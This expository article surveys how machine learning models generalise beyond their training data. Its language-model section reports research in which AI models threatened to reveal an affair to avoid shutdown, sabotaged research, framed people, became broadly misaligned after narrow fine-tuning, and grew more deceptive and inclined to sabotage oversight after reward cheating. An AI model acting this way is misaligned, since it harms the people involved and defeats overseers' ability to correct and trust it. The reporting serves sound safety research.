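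They also found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where reweighting greatly improves the model for one task and makes it much worse for the other. Reweighting gives more influence to the training examples closest to the new inputs, which helps if the smoothness assumption holds and close inputs have the same correct output.

### Why the weights can lose their effect

Weighting the examples matters when a model can't fit them all and must trade error on some for error on others. If a network fits every example exactly, all the errors are zero, and they remain zero when multiplied by any weights.

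In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights and the labels had no clear relation. Byrd and Lipton then took a vote among nine runs for each weight. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of single runs that differed only in their random start.

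A classifier's training penalty never quite reaches zero, but a small example shows why the weights still fade. Suppose a model gives each input the score ax + b and labels it a dog if the score is positive. The training data are one dog at x = 1 with a weight of 256 and one cat at x = −1 with a weight of 1. With a penalty that shrinks exponentially as the score moves to the correct side, training minimises

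256 × e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b))

For any a, the best b is ln(256)/2, or about 2.8, which puts the boundary between dogs and cats at x = −2.8/a. When a is 4, the boundary is at −0.69, much closer to the cat. But raising a lowers both penalties, so training keeps raising it. When a reaches 100, the boundary is at −0.03, almost exactly halfway.

Weight decay stops *a* from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect. The size of the effect then depends on both the strength of the decay and the importance weights, so it is hard to choose either. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a general theory of how the effect fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reran the cat and dog experiment and found that the effect had gone after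 about 230 passes through the training data.

Many networks never train for that long. Byrd and Lipton also weighted a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. Its results took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people usually stop after three or four. Weights can also work well on noisy data, as Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*. They trained pavement robots to imitate human drivers, using only two passes through the data. Most of the records showed a robot going straight ahead, much as most of the smelter's records were near the average. With ordinary squared error, the robots learned to drive straight unless they were about to hit something. Making errors on turns count up to ten times as much helped them to follow their goals.

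Thinning is cruder, but Byrd and Lipton found that it does change what a fully trained network predicts. Weighting would probably have worked for Lindh, because the smelter network had about 400 connections and about 1,000 noisy training examples, and so was unlikely to fit them all exactly. If the next year's temperatures were going to resemble the last year's, the full set of records was already representative, and thinning would have made it less so. If hot days were going to become more common, or mistakes on them were going to matter more, the students could have given those inputs more weight without discarding any records.

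### The domain adaptation bound

A more general result limits the error in use even when the right outputs may have changed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every yes-or-no classifier in a given family,

error in use ≤ error in training + d/2 + λ

where both errors are true rates, not rates on a sample. The other two terms need some explanation:

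- **d/2** measures how far apart the two input distributions are, as far as this family of models is concerned. Take two models from the family and find the probability that they disagree, once for training inputs and once for inputs in use. The largest gap between those two probabilities, over all pairs of models, is d/2.
- **λ** is the lowest total error of any single model in the family, adding its error in training to its error in use. It is large if no model does well on both.

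To prove the bound, let h be the trained model and h* the model with the lowest total error across training and use. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d/2 higher in use than in training. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that probability is at most the sum of their training errors. The error of h in use is therefore at most its training error plus d/2 plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in training and in use.

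Suppose the model family is flexible enough to contain two models that disagree on every input from condition B and on none from condition A. They disagree on 10% of training inputs and 50% of inputs in use, so d/2 is the difference, 40 percentage points. Even if some model in the family makes no errors, so that λ is 0, the bound on the error in use is 3% + 40% = 43%, while the actual error is 7%.

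Estimating d from samples adds a further margin that depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points its models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10 and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the margin at 95% confidence is 57 points. Reducing it to 5 points requires about two million inputs from each distribution.

The bound is therefore more useful for identifying the conditions for success than for guaranteeing a particular error rate. Engineers can estimate d without knowing any correct outputs, but they can't estimate λ that way. In the example with alternating inputs, d is tiny and λ is close to 1. The impossibility theorems show that, without correct outputs from use, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift when only d or only λ is known to be small.

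### Prediction ranges under covariate shift

Split conformal prediction, which uses calibration errors to set a range for each output, also allows reweighting. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) sort the errors as before, but add up their weights instead of counting them. For 90% coverage, they stop at the error where the running sum reaches 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new input's weight, which is treated as if it belonged to an infinitely large error.

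Suppose a model's temperature errors are spread evenly between 0 and 5 degrees in condition A and between 0 and 20 degrees in condition B. If 90% of the training data come from A, the ordinary method gives a range of plus or minus 4.9 degrees. If the model is then used equally in both conditions, this range contains the true temperature in 97% of A cases but only 24% of B cases, or 61% overall. The weighted method widens the range to plus or minus 16 degrees, which covers all A cases and 80% of B cases and so restores overall coverage to 90%.

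*KMM-CP* (2026) states that the theorem requires covariate shift and calibration data that can include every kind of input that occurs in use. If B supplies only one calibration record in 10,000, a new input from B carries a third of the total weight. The running total then can't reach 90% before the infinite error, so the method returns an unlimited range. The engineers can't use that range to run a furnace, but they can take it as a warning that they have too little relevant data.

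Large weights also make coverage vary more from one calibration set to the next. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that aiming for somewhat higher coverage gives a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use, at a chosen level of confidence. In the paper's example, the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. A cruder bound, based on the largest weight, in effect divides the size of the calibration set by 21. By the rule of thumb for effective sample size, the reduction is only about a sixth.

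### Remade tests and web-scale images

Reweighting can't add information about inputs missing from the sample. The alternative is to collect so much varied data that few inputs remain unfamiliar. Researchers have tested this idea longest in image recognition, mostly with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and classifiers did worse on it than on the original. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, also does worse on the new set. *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that one version of CLIP had an accuracy of 66.7% on the original photographs, 60.9% on the new set and 46.1% on sketches. Since OpenAI didn't train CLIP specifically on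 ImageNet, part of its drop on the new set is probably because the photographs are harder to classify.

When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar images against their accuracy on shifted ones, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how this pattern, called accuracy on the line, lets people predict a model's accuracy after a shift from its accuracy before it. CLIP was much more accurate on sketches and paintings than the line for older models predicted, which looked like evidence that training on web-scale data had solved the loss of accuracy on shifted images.

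Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked whether CLIP had simply seen many such pictures. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 7.9% of a set of 200 million web images were renditions. They then trained new CLIP models from scratch on sets of about 57 million images and tested them on cleaned test sets:

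| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was only about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on the same number of random web images. The ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. However, a model that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them.

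More varied training data can also help a model handle a kind of image missing from that data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained on several styles did better on a style left out of training than models trained almost entirely on photographs.

By 2025, the standard tests of blurred and noisy images were familiar to web-trained models, because the web is full of such images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur there, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles that are themselves pictures, or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 models and compared them with 19 people, who made 11,400 judgements in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead.

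This is good evidence that models trained on varied data can cope with some distortions they have probably never seen. But one large model that scored 99.8% on undistorted images averaged 57% on the distorted ones, and 25% on those with stickers. After training on 336,000 images with the same distortions, it averaged 88%. People also found many of these images hard, so a model that matches human accuracy is not necessarily reliable.

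### Variety against quantity

Larger datasets are often more varied too, and several recent experiments separate the effects of quantity and variety. Suomela and colleagues had 4,565 hours of driving data from pavement robots in 161 places across 35 countries. They trained 21 models on different numbers of places and hours, then tested them on real robots at four new sites in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. Their experiments covered 125 kilometres.

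Collecting more hours of data from the same places made almost no difference beyond about two hours per place. Doubling the number of places cut failures by about 15%. Four test sites are too few to establish this trend firmly, but if it continues, halving the failures would take about 21 times as many places, and cutting them by 90% would take about 23,000 times as many.

The same study compared varied data with representative data:

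| Training data | Human interventions per 100 metres | Average distance before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours from the test site | 1.86 | 39 m |
| 3,600 hours from 153 other places | 0.86 | 64 m |
| Both | 0.67 | 123 m |

Suomela and colleagues emphasise that the models trained with large-scale data had similar success rates. However, adding 25 hours of local data, which enlarged the dataset by less than 1%, nearly doubled the distance the robot travelled before its first failure. Varied data helped more than a small local sample but didn't make that sample unnecessary.

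*DIVE* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents trained to use software tools. Agents trained on 12,000 examples from up to four subject areas did better on unfamiliar tests than agents trained on 48,000 examples of one kind of research task. More examples of that one kind mainly improved familiar routines, and could even widen the gap on most unfamiliar tests.

The benefit of more varied data also depends on what varies. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a study of robots handling objects, practising with one object in more scenes raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. With new objects, success fell below the robot's starting level under both methods, and recovered under only one as the number of scenes grew. When the robot trained on eight tasks, varying the scenes gave 6.6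 points more success in new scenes than varying the objects did, but 9.4 points less with new objects. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) also concludes that varied surroundings and objects are crucial, while other kinds of variety may matter less or even confuse the robot.

Nobody can collect every combination of scene, object, light and viewpoint, so it matters whether models can combine what they have seen separately. Suppose the right output is the sum of one number for an object's shape and another for its colour. Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen examples determine the outputs for all 100. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that seeing more combinations pushed image models towards such an additive structure, while more data alone did not. Existing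 models, including CLIP, had this structure only in part. Netanyahu and colleagues proved a related guarantee for new combinations of familiar parts, provided the true function has a simple enough structure.

Returns to variety may also diminish. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built training tasks for agents from four factors with 4, 4, 3 and 8 settings, which allow 384 structures. New structures kept helping even after every pair of settings had appeared, but on logarithmic scales the slope of the improvement fell from 0.44 to 0.36 as the number of structures rose from 4 to 384. To go beyond 384, the designers would have to think of new factors, because more computing power can't produce more combinations of the old ones.

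### Experiments that would decide between them

The quickest way to check a particular machine is to test it on a random sample of inputs from actual use for which the correct outputs are known. In the example with conditions A and B, engineers could use 1,000 such cases to measure the 7% error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. They would not need weights or have to assume covariate shift, and the sample would also reveal a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. This works only if they can collect the sample before a mistake does serious harm.

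It is less clear whether scale can replace missing examples. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger training sets, but theirs contained tens of millions of images, and the largest web collections contain billions. Researchers could test this by removing one kind of input from a collection of that size, training models on increasing amounts of the rest, and comparing each with a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. If the ratio of 0.4 rose steadily towards 1, scale would be making up for the missing kind. If it stayed flat, developers would still have to find out what their data lack and collect it.

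## How far language models carry narrow training to new situations

Listing the kinds of photograph missing from a dataset is hard, and doing the same for the text that a language model receives is impossible. A language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first learns from a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web, which is called pre-training. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example conversations, and reward good replies, to make it a helpful assistant that avoids doing harm.

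This later training covers only a tiny part of the model's use. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible prompts of 100 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the examples in any training set. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used 2.15 million conversations to turn their models into assistants. People also keep finding new uses for models. According to Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the safety training for Claude 4, a 2025 family of Anthropic models, was mostly ordinary chat. That was enough for chatting, but not for work as agents, in which the models read files, send emails and run programs by themselves.

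At the smelter, each day had one correct temperature, and the error was the distance from it. A prompt usually has many acceptable replies, so developers care more about the behaviour behind the replies than about any single one. Suppose every training example shows an assistant refusing to blackmail a manager. The model might learn to refuse blackmail, to refuse anything in stories that look like these, or never to harm people for the sake of a goal. All three rules fit every example, so by DeMers's counting argument the examples alone can't determine which one the model learns. The rules lead to different behaviour only in a new situation, such as a chance to falsify a safety report.

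### Cases, advice and principles

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is given emails showing that a company is about to shut it down and that the employee in charge is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would prevent this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were pre-trained before Anthropic published the tests, so their pre-training data could not have described them.

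The main score was how often a model took the harmful option, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A separate automated audit checked for a wider range of misbehaviour.

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas much like the tests, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new replies with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. The new replies discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just passing over the harmful option, and training on them worked much better.

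In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. As a last step, Claude rewrote every reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful choices |
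|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, harmless replies | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, replies with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |
| Advice, with the final rewriting | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the results of the largest set of cases with about 1/28 as much text. But it had almost no effect without the final rewriting, so moving the dilemma from the AI to the user cannot explain the success by itself. The quality of the reasoning in the replies accounted for most of the improvement with both kinds of data.

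The two kinds of training differed more clearly in the audit, where training on cases didn't improve the results and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, followed the same pattern. Its training included cases like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can hide a problem without fixing it. Armstrong's look-up table, filled in with the right outputs for the test cases, is the extreme example.

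Their other approach was closer to pre-training. They generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but a large mix of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Rewriting the documents as chats made them worse at teaching the constitution's contents. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

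Making ordinary safety exercises more varied, by adding software tools and more complicated instructions, also gave a small but significant improvement on the dilemmas, even though no exercise required the tools.

These are one company's results on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why several of the methods work. They also caution that the methods alone are not enough to ensure that a model is aligned.

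A fictional test is a good guide to real use only if a model responds properly to signs that a situation is real. In September 2026 Anthropic described cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models were falsely told they were in a simulation. The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. Separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, were much more likely to interpret the same evidence as coming from a real system when they received it without the preceding context.

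### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on a narrow set of cases can change its behaviour too little outside those cases, or too much. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear in a control experiment in which the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

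Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result with more controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

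The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing that training doesn't fully explain it. It also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. But models rewarded for cheating on real programming tasks didn't become broadly malicious, although they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

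Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on just 200 harmless examples. Afterwards, they no longer found the misalignment in their tests.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that such a cure can be misleading. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them ordinary and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and the misbehaviour went well beyond poisoned recipes.

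They also trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they asked the same questions with an instruction to answer as text in the programming language Python, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations left the same weakness.

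Even training on the educational control examples made a later model, GPT-4.1, give misaligned answers to prompts that mentioned an educational purpose.

These models resemble Armstrong's network, which passes every test on whole numbers but fails on the values between them. DeMers doubted that ordinary training would produce such a network, and the training data here did contain bad examples. But nobody designed the wider misbehaviour or chose fishing trips as its trigger, and a developer who tested the models only on general questions would have found nothing wrong.

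### The character that fits the examples

During pre-training, a language model learns to represent many characters, because predicting what a person in a novel or a web forum will write next requires representing what that person is like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training mainly selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. This could explain how narrow training carries over to new situations, since each example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

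A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose there are three possible characters, each with a starting weight that reflects how plausible it is before fine-tuning:

| Character | Starting weight | Probability of writing insecure code unasked | Probability of a helpful reply in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful everywhere | 98.9% | 1% | 100% |
| Malicious everywhere | 1% | 90% | 50% |
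| Malicious only in code | 0.1% | 90% | 100% |

After each training example, every character's weight is multiplied by the probability that the character would give the reply in that example, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%. After ten examples of insecure code, "malicious everywhere" has 91% of the weight and "malicious only in code" has 9%. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes malicious behaviour likely in other situations too. More insecure code can't change the ratio, because both characters are equally likely to write it. The broad character has more weight only because it started with more, perhaps because a trait without exceptions is simpler.

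If ten helpful chats are then added, each one halves the weight of "malicious everywhere" relative to "malicious only in code", and "malicious only in code" ends with 99% of the total weight. The model then behaves well in chat and badly in contexts involving code, much as Dubiński and colleagues found. If the users had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, and the weights would hardly have changed. That fits the original result of the educational control, but not the misalignment that returned when prompts mentioned education.

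Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but there is some evidence from inside the models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal values, or activations, into features people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Marks and colleagues note that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training documents.

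This explanation is too flexible. If it allows characters that are malicious only when code or fish come up, it can fit almost any result after the fact. Predicting a result in advance requires knowing the starting weights.

### What pre-training contributes

Those weights presumably come from pre-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the features that control misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This connects the stories to the features, but doesn't show that removing the stories from the training data would change the model.

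Tice and colleagues ran the controlled experiment. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. The added documents made up about 1% of the total. The models then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the AI's own aims. Some questions had matching documents in the added text, and others did not:

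| Text about AI in pre-training | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would give 50%, so the first model was not far from guessing. The large effect came from the documents about aligned AIs. It carried over to questions those documents didn't cover, and it remained after the models were given the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. However, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, so the effects of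 pre-training don't simply persist.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on its pre-training in situations its safety training doesn't cover. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This resembles the drift towards a constant output that Kang and colleagues found in image networks, except that the language model falls back on what its pre-training documents suggest an AI would do.

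### Distance from the training data

A third explanation needs no characters. The effects of training may simply be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data and fade with distance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, run the model on the harmful training prompts, record its activations in a middle layer, and average them.
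2. Record the activations for each of 822 test prompts and calculate their distance from that average. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.
3. Fine-tune the model, then have another model rate how evil its answers are, from 0 to 100.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less evil. For the models before fine-tuning, it averaged only −0.07. The −0.73 figure overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could use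 activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the later answers would be.

Format mattered as well as content. Li and colleagues changed the format but kept the harmful content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as program code. Such changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the model had learned to play a malicious character, it should be about as malicious in either format, so this result favours the explanation based on distance from the training data.

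Misaligned models may not share one internal cause. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the pattern of activations linked to its own misalignment reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing from the same model the pattern found in a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. However, Wang and colleagues found the same feature in all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, so the result may depend on the model or on the method.

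Distance doesn't explain everything either. Adding a few random tokens to a prompt changed the answers a good deal, but the change in distance did not predict how they changed. Kutasov and colleagues' advice is also hard to explain by distance, because it resembled the tests much less than the cases did but worked at least as well.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations can all be partly right, because pre-training could supply the characters while distance determines where each one appears. But they predict different results for some experiments that researchers could run now.

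Researchers could fine-tune all four of Tice and colleagues' models on the same insecure code. If the malicious character comes from pre-training, the model pre-trained on text about aligned AIs should become less misaligned than the others, however far the test prompts are from the code. If only that distance matters, all four should change by similar amounts.

Researchers could test whether the character implied by training answers affects how far the training generalises. They would write two sets of wrong answers to the same questions, in the same format and at the same length, with one set reading as honest mistakes and the other as deliberate harm. If character matters, the effects of training on the deliberately harmful set should spread further, even to test prompts equally similar to both sets.

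The advice data offer the most useful test for developers. Researchers could use Li and colleagues' method to measure how far the advice and the cases each lie from the situations in the audit. The advice looks less similar to the audit to a human reader, but it may be closer in the model's activations, in which case distance could still explain its success. Researchers should also train on equal amounts of advice and cases, each with and without good reasoning, and run the full audit on all four models. If good reasoning improved the audit results equally for both, developers could concentrate on explaining the right behaviour. If only the advice helped, they would also need to choose training situations unlike their tests.

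## Whether a proved output range makes a system safe

A limit on a model's output that holds whatever the model has learned is useful if nobody can tell from its training how it will behave in a new situation. Engineers can prove such a limit or build it in, but keeping the output within a range does not by itself keep people safe.

Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, list what a safety argument must show. The network must compute the intended function, or at least a safe part of it. Its behaviour must be predictable and repeatable, even if it goes on learning. It must tolerate faulty inputs, which they define as inputs outside the specified set, though they consider this optional for some uses. It must not produce hazardous outputs. A proved output range can meet only the last requirement, and only if someone has correctly identified the hazardous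 outputs.

### When the excursion is the safe response

Fahlman's example of an aircraft that must turn without snapping off its wings shows how a large excursion can be the safer response.

Suppose a network plans an aircraft's altitude. In the training data, the aircraft climbs through 1,000 metres at 20 metres a second, and eight seconds later it descends through 1,000 metres at the same speed. Reversing the vertical speed steadily takes an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, about half that of gravity, and carries the aircraft 40 metres above both training points. Clipping the plan at 1,000 metres removes the extra 40 metres, but the aircraft must then stop climbing instantly. Even stopping over a tenth of a second would take an acceleration of 200 metres per second squared, about 20 times that of gravity, which is far more than an airliner's wings can withstand.

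Armstrong accepted the point and noted that clipping doesn't help someone who wants to allow some excursions and prevent others. In the altitude example, the clip limits the wrong quantity. An engineer who knows what breaks wings would limit the acceleration instead, but that knowledge comes from aeronautics, not from the network or its training outputs.

### Permitted commands that end in a collision

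Safety often depends on a sequence of outputs. Suppose a network controls a car's acceleration, and a verifier has proved that its commands always lie between −5 and 2 metres per second squared, the limits of the brakes and the engine. The car is 100 metres behind another, which is moving at a steady speed, and is closing at 20 metres a second. The network commands 0 for 3.5 seconds, which shrinks the gap to 30 metres, and then brakes as hard as it can. Slowing to the other car's speed requires a gap of 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, so the cars collide at a relative speed of 10 metres a second even though every command was within the proved range.

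Which commands are safe depends on the gap p and the closing speed v. Suppose the network picks a new acceleration a every T seconds, and the strongest braking is B. While the car is still closing, it can avoid a collision after the next command if

p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)

The left side is the gap at the end of the interval, and the right side is the distance the car would then need to stop under full braking. With T = 0.5 and v = 20, the network may coast only if the gap is more than 50 metres, so this rule would have made the car start braking after 2.5 seconds.

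The rule also guarantees that the car never collides, however long the journey, if the gap starts out larger than the braking distance, v²/(2B). Full braking then satisfies the rule, so the network has at least one permitted command. Any permitted command leaves the new gap larger than the new braking distance, so the same reasoning applies to the next command.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this kind of argument into a general method called VerSAILLE:

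1. An engineer writes a control envelope, which is a rule that gives the permitted commands in every state.
2. A theorem prover establishes that any controller obeying the rule is safe for ever, given the system's equations of motion.
3. The method converts the rule into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.
4. A network verifier checks that condition in every state that the safety proof covers.

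The verifier needs to consider only one command at a time, and the theorem prover doesn't need the network's weights. However, the conditions contain terms such as v², and most network verifiers accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues therefore added a procedure called Mosaic, which encloses the curves between straight lines, divides up the inputs so that the verifier never covers the same part twice, and checks each apparent violation against the exact curve. In their aircraft study, simple rewriting could have produced 39 trillion verifier queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

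For car-following networks, the method either proved safety or found every violation in 47 to 300 seconds. The aircraft networks give pilots one of nine pieces of advice on climbing or descending, based partly on the previous advice. For an approaching aircraft in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved two of eight cases safe, those in which the previous advice was not to climb or not to descend. Each of the other six had thousands of separate regions of unsafe inputs. In one of them, the system has told a pilot to climb but then advises descending, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. Both pieces of advice are permitted, so no limit on single outputs would have caught this. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search found failures even in the two cases proved safe for level flight.

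A network for steering an airship performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. It would have scored well on DeMers's measure of average error.

In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) insert a trained network into a spacecraft's equations of motion. They use polynomials to describe where a whole set of starting positions leads, then bound those polynomials with interval arithmetic. If the approximation is too rough over a set, the program splits the set. For a spacecraft meeting a target in orbit, they required it to arrive within roughly 5 metres of the target's position and 0.01 metres a second of its speed. The method assessed 92.2% of the starting region as safe. The rest lay in 5 of the 35 sets, where the bounds exceeded these limits,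 although this doesn't prove that the spacecraft would miss.

A second network, which steered a spacecraft from Earth to Mars, did much worse. Even the slightest displacement in certain directions meant the spacecraft might arrive too fast, and Evans and Armellin judged that the network might need retraining. Even the favourable results fall slightly short of proof, because the method estimates the error of its polynomials by extrapolation.

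All these results depend on the equations of motion. The car-following proof assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies once that car brakes.

### Inputs that nobody can describe

The car-following network receives two numbers, and limits for both are easy to state. If the car relied on a camera, the input region would have to include every picture the camera could take of a car 50 metres ahead, in any weather and from any angle, and nobody can write down that set. Proofs about images instead cover small changes to particular pictures. Teuber and colleagues note that tools can sometimes verify networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units, but only over tiny fractions of the input space. The largest network they verified over its full range of inputs had 270 ReLU units.

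Engineers can divide the task, using one network to estimate the gap from the picture and a second, verified one to control the car. If they subtract 2 metres from every estimate, the proof still holds as long as no estimate is more than 2 metres too high. That condition depends on the pictures the car will encounter, so engineers can only test it on a sample. If they find no such error in 10,000 test pictures, the rule of three puts the error rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. At ten pictures a second, that still allows up to about 11 bad estimates an hour. One bad estimate need not cause a crash, but the car's safety now depends on representative data as well as on the proof. A detector of unfamiliar pictures would help, but it could miss some.

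### Proofs about exact numbers, computers that round

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. In this format 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of 1, while reordering it as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives the right answer. Armstrong mentioned the issue in 1992 but did not know whether lower precision would make excursions larger or smaller.

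In Armstrong's own network, rounding changes the outputs at whole numbers by only a few millionths. But suppose the network had a final step that added 2^30 to the output and then subtracted it. In exact arithmetic, this step would do nothing, and the output would still provably lie between −40 and 40. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers just below 2^30 are 64 apart, so the output at x = 1/2 would become −64, which is outside the proved range.

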